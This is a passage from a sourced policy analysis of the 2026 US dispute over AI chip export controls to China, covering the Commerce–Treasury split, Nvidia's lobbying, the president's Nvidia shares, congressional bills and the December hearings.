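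A Commerce spokesperson disputed part of this account, telling the same two journalists that Bessent and Lutnick "had no such conversation" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick*). The sources are anonymous and mostly seem to be Lutnick's opponents, so the dialogue deserves some caution. But Bessent confirmed the main point on television, saying that Treasury, State, Defense and the trade representative had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months and that "Commerce has the pen" (Catalini and Rugaber, *NVIDIA SCANDAL SPARKS TRUMP CABINET SPLIT*).

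Ten days after the Oval Office meeting, BIS released the rule on rented chips and said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Neither can issue export regulations, so Commerce still had to publish it. Rubio is acting national security adviser as well as secretary of state, so BIS was crediting the rule to two of the people who had argued against Lutnick. Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, told the *Washington Post* that the wording suggested Commerce had been "dragged kicking and screaming over the finish line" (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman (2026), in *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House*).

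Although the rule was already public, Trump sounded undecided the next morning. He told reporters that he understood "both sides", that a crackdown could cause "a blow-up with China", and that he would make a decision. A White House spokesperson defended the rule the same day as a way to send advanced chips to American AI companies instead of "Chinese shell companies", but did not answer questions about the split in the cabinet.

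### How much the split explains

Selling H200s while restricting rentals is inconsistent partly because Commerce ran the sales policy, while officials who distrusted Commerce wrote the rental policy. This division also explains why loosening was faster than tightening. Loosening took five weeks because Commerce, which publishes the rules, was willing. Tightening took about six months from Trump's first reported approval, although the two measures are not identical, and Commerce did issue its guidance on Chinese subsidiaries during that time.

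Commerce's control of the paperwork matters most for the Entity List. The interagency committee that decides on additions can add a company by majority vote, so State, Defense and Treasury may have had the votes to list Megaspeed. But Commerce publishes the committee's decisions, and Kessler told other officials that Megaspeed was "a decision for the secretary". As of 11 November 2026, Commerce had not added any company to the list in more than a year, according to Curi and Caputo.

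Trump shares the blame with Lutnick. The pause in new listings began around the time of the trade truce with China, and avoiding a quarrel with Beijing was Trump's policy as much as Lutnick's. One official described Lutnick meeting Trump privately to change his mind, which could work only if Trump was open to persuasion. In May, Trump also received the intelligence memo warning about Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, the Megaspeed executive. He had six months in which he could have ordered Commerce to act by a fixed date.

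The April 2025 restriction on the H20 and its reversal in July fit the same pattern, because the same president accepted both. Rivalry among his officials affects which argument he hears last and how quickly anyone carries out his decision, but it doesn't explain why he finds both arguments convincing.

### Nvidia's access

Huang had unusually good access to Trump. He visited the White House on 29 September 2026 to discuss AI safety, and in October Trump gave him a National Medal of Science. After Huang resigned in November, Trump said that having him back "certainly isn't a bad idea". Bessent had just said on television that Nvidia should look outside the company for its next chief executive. The board reinstated Huang a week later.

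Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, handled much of the daily contact with government officials. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reports that he spoke to officials, including Lutnick, several times a day. CBS put total spending at $10.5 million, which Nvidia's data centre business takes in about every 13 minutes. The exact figure is uncertain, because Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, compared it with Nvidia's disclosures and found that they did not fully match.

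Nvidia's opponents spend heavily too. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone spent more on federal lobbying than Nvidia, and Anthropic and OpenAI together spent a record $3.17 million (Stan, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, 2026). Lobbying by AI companies rose sharply again in the third quarter (POGO, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026). These totals include lobbying on subjects other than chips, but they make it unlikely that Nvidia outspent everyone and suggest that its advantage came from personal access.

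The most serious allegation concerns draft rules. On 3 December, Democratic senator Andy Kim said Teter had told congressional investigators the day before that Commerce let him help shape export rules before issuing them. Kim added that Teter had shared draft directives with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance (Lotz and Pantazi (2026), in *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*). This is Kim's account of the testimony, and it does not specify which drafts.

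Regulators often consult the companies they regulate because those companies understand the products, and BIS needs Nvidia's help to write limits that make technical sense. Sharing drafts with the restricted buyers is much harder to defend, because a leaked draft lets them stockpile chips before the limits take effect. BIS skips public comment to try to prevent this.

Nvidia says, as Huang told the senators, that it will follow whatever policy the government chooses. The *New York Times* reported that Kessler abruptly stopped an investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened, but a person familiar with the investigation told Catalini and Rugaber that Nvidia had not intervened. Nvidia has also lost important arguments. Washington still refuses to let it sell Blackwells to China, and the November rule cost it business in Southeast Asia.

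### The president's shares

Trump also owns Nvidia stock. Officials disclose the value of each investment as a range, so the exact value of his holding isn't public. His annual report lists at least $12 million at the end of 2025 (ABC News' *Trump owned at least $12 million in Nvidia stock* (2026)). A *Washington Post* review of his reported trades put the holding at between $13 million and $62 million at the end of August 2026, up from at most $1.3 million at the end of 2024 (EconoTimes' *Disclosure Review Suggests Trump Held Up to $62 Million in Nvidia Stock* (2026)). Nvidia's share price rose by about two-fifths in 2025, so most of the increase in his holding that year came from buying shares.

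CNBC counted 103 Nvidia trades in Trump's accounts between January 2025 and August 2026, worth between $27 million and $97.5 million in total, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Investment Accounts Logged 103 Nvidia Trades Through August* (2026). News organisations disagree about the maximum value of his September purchases, which is $265,000 in Reuters' *Trump bought up to US$265,000 of Nvidia stock in September, disclosure shows* (2026) and $380,000 in Mollman's *Trump Discloses Hundreds of Stock Trades, Including Nvidia, SpaceX* (2026). Both figures are small compared with his whole holding.

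The White House says that independent financial institutions manage the money and that neither Trump nor his family can influence what they buy or sell. The disclosures do not contradict this, but a president who knows he owns the shares can still gain from a decision that raises their price. If approving a chip sale raised Nvidia's share price by 1 per cent, a holding of that size would gain between $130,000 and $620,000. Richard Painter, the chief White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, told Mollman that he also worried about trading on government information that the public does not have.

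The main criminal law on conflicts of interest covers cabinet secretaries but exempts the president. Bessent would have to sell any Nvidia shares he owned or stay out of the decision, but Trump does not. There is no evidence that Trump's shares changed any chip decision. He approved action against Nvidia's customers three times while his accounts held the stock, and Nvidia earns only a small part of its revenue from China. The arrangement is still bad because Americans cannot check his motives for a decision that only he can make.

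### The bills in Congress

Members of both parties have tried to move some of these decisions into law.

Republican senator Jim Banks wrote the GAIN AI Act in 2025 to give American buyers priority for AI chips. Before selling advanced chips to China or another country under an arms embargo, a company would have had to certify that it had offered them to American customers and had no American orders waiting. The bill would also have made it easier for trusted American companies to ship chips to their own data centres abroad.

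That helps explain who supported the bill. Microsoft backed it publicly, and Amazon's cloud business reportedly did so in private. Both compete for scarce chips and build data centres overseas. Anthropic, which needs compute and competes with Chinese developers, also supported it. Nvidia said that sales to China did not deprive American customers and that the bill would restrict competition. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators removed it in December after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. The certification about American orders in BIS's January rule copied the bill's central idea, but the administration can change the rule whenever it likes.

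Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced H.R. 6875 after Trump approved the H200 for sale to China. The bill would have barred BIS from licensing certain chips for China and other named countries unless Congress enacted a joint resolution approving the sale, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress could therefore have blocked a sale by doing nothing. Mast's committee backed the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026.

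**The AI Overwatch Act.** Mast's bill also carried this name, and in July 2026 Banks got a Senate version into the 2027 defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). By December, negotiators had settled on a ban of at least 18 months on selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern. They included wording on remote access that Dave McCormick, another Republican senator, supported. Congress would also get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

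A right to block chip sales gives Congress much less power than a right to approve them. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can overturn an executive decision only by passing a measure and sending it to the president. To stop an H200 licence, both chambers would have to pass a resolution within 30 days. Trump would then have to sign it, against his own policy, or two-thirds of each chamber would have to override his veto. Congress has a similar power over arms sales. In 2019 it passed resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override him.

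According to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026), the two companies lobbied the administration in September to remove or soften the chip provisions. Nvidia's public position seemed to have changed by the December hearing. Banks accused the company of spending $5 million against his earlier bill and asked Huang about "now" supporting it.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, would regulate the use of chips over a network, whereas the November rule covers shipments. BIS could require a licence for a Chinese company's remote access wherever the chips are, and the bill's wording could extend this to chips in the United States. The bill would also give BIS a firmer legal basis for such controls. Cloud companies would bear most of the cost, because they would have to check who their customers are and turn some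 away.

The MATCH Act, a newer proposal, covers chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their controls with Washington's. An early version would have banned servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators changed the ban to a requirement for American permission. ASML has a lot to lose, since it expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The act would close some of the gaps that let Chinese factories keep older machines running.

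| Bill | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Negotiators dropped it from the previous year's defence bill |
| H.R. 6875 | Passed by committee; negotiators used a weaker form of review |
| AI Overwatch Act | Agreed for the 2027 defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Agreed for the 2027 defence bill |
| Chip Security Act, on tracking exported chips | Agreed for the 2027 defence bill |
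| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House but not the Senate |

The defence bill is useful to supporters of the chip provisions because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the chip provisions needed, though both chambers still had to vote on the final text. He had not backed them before, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Trump could veto the bill, but Congress overrode his 2020 veto of a defence bill.

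Public opinion favours the sponsors, at least on the most advanced chips. In a Reagan Institute survey, 57 per cent of Americans wanted strict limits on selling these chips to China and 36 per cent did not (IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026)). The result is weak evidence of opinion on the H200, which is no longer among the most advanced.

### The December hearings

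Congress has been investigating how the administration applied the existing rules. Scott opened Huang's Senate hearing by saying that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted to know "why our government let him" pursue Chinese sales (Hendrix).

Lutnick could answer that better than Huang. He agreed to testify on 10 December and then withdrew, which Scott called "troubling and potentially telling" (*US Commerce Secy Howard Lutnick will testify on NVIDIA exports* (2026)). Scott also ordered Nvidia, Megaspeed and Supermicro to preserve their documents, and threatened to compel Lutnick to appear. After the White House stepped in, Lutnick accepted a new date, 17 December. Thom Tillis, a Republican, still pressed the committee to authorise a subpoena, which it did on 3 December by voice vote with no audible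 opposition. If Lutnick fails to appear, Scott can issue the subpoena without another vote.

Republicans have rarely challenged Trump's cabinet this way. Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said something had gone "badly wrong" at the Commerce Department. Other lawmakers have suggested taking export controls away from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, cutting his department's funding or removing him from office (Mollman, 2026, *Howard Lutnick’s Nvidia testimony*). A White House official replied that Trump "maintains complete confidence in the secretary".

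The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. They will choose the committee chairs, who can call witnesses and seek subpoenas without Republican agreement. Warren, Kim and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, were already pressing Trump over chip controls during Xi's September visit (Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026)). Passing laws will be harder, because most Senate bills need 60 votes and Trump can veto whatever passes. The Remote Access Security Act, like any other pending bill, will lapse if Congress does not enact it by early January, and its sponsors would have to start again.

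### Executive discretion or law?

The best reason to leave chip policy to the executive is that it can act faster than Congress. Nvidia designed the A800 around BIS's first limits within weeks, and a law with fixed technical thresholds would be just as easy to design around and much slower to correct. BIS put the November rule into force four days after releasing it. Congress has worked on the GAIN AI Act and its successors for more than a year without enacting a limit on chip sales.

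Discretion also gives the president something to trade. If a statute had imposed the 2025 control on chip design software, Trump could not have lifted it within weeks to get magnets for American car factories. But Beijing also knows that asking the president to lift a control might work. If the law banned Blackwell sales to China, the president could refuse Xi without insulting him and would have nothing to gain by reconsidering at the next summit.

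A ban is also harder to lobby against once it is law. Nvidia needed to persuade Trump to get the H200 approved. To repeal a ban, it would need majorities in both chambers and a president willing to sign. Lobbyists would try harder to stop the law from passing, as they did in 2025, but they would have to do it in front of many more people.

Predictability matters to companies and allies as well. A data centre operator in Johor can plan around an 18-month ban more easily than around a policy that may depend on who spoke to the president last. So can the Dutch and Japanese governments, whose companies have given up sales to China.

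The defence bill divides the work sensibly, with Congress setting the upper limit and BIS handling the details. Its effects would be smaller than its supporters suggest, because Trump already refuses to sell Blackwells to China. It would mainly stop him from declaring them obsolete before mid-2028. He would still make decisions on the H200, subject to a review that he could veto.

These limits on sales would also do little to prevent delays like the one over Megaspeed, when Commerce failed to use a power it already had. Congress could instead require Commerce to publish an Entity List decision within, say, 30 days of a majority vote by the committee, unless the president objects in writing. That would keep the president in charge and show when he was responsible for a delay.
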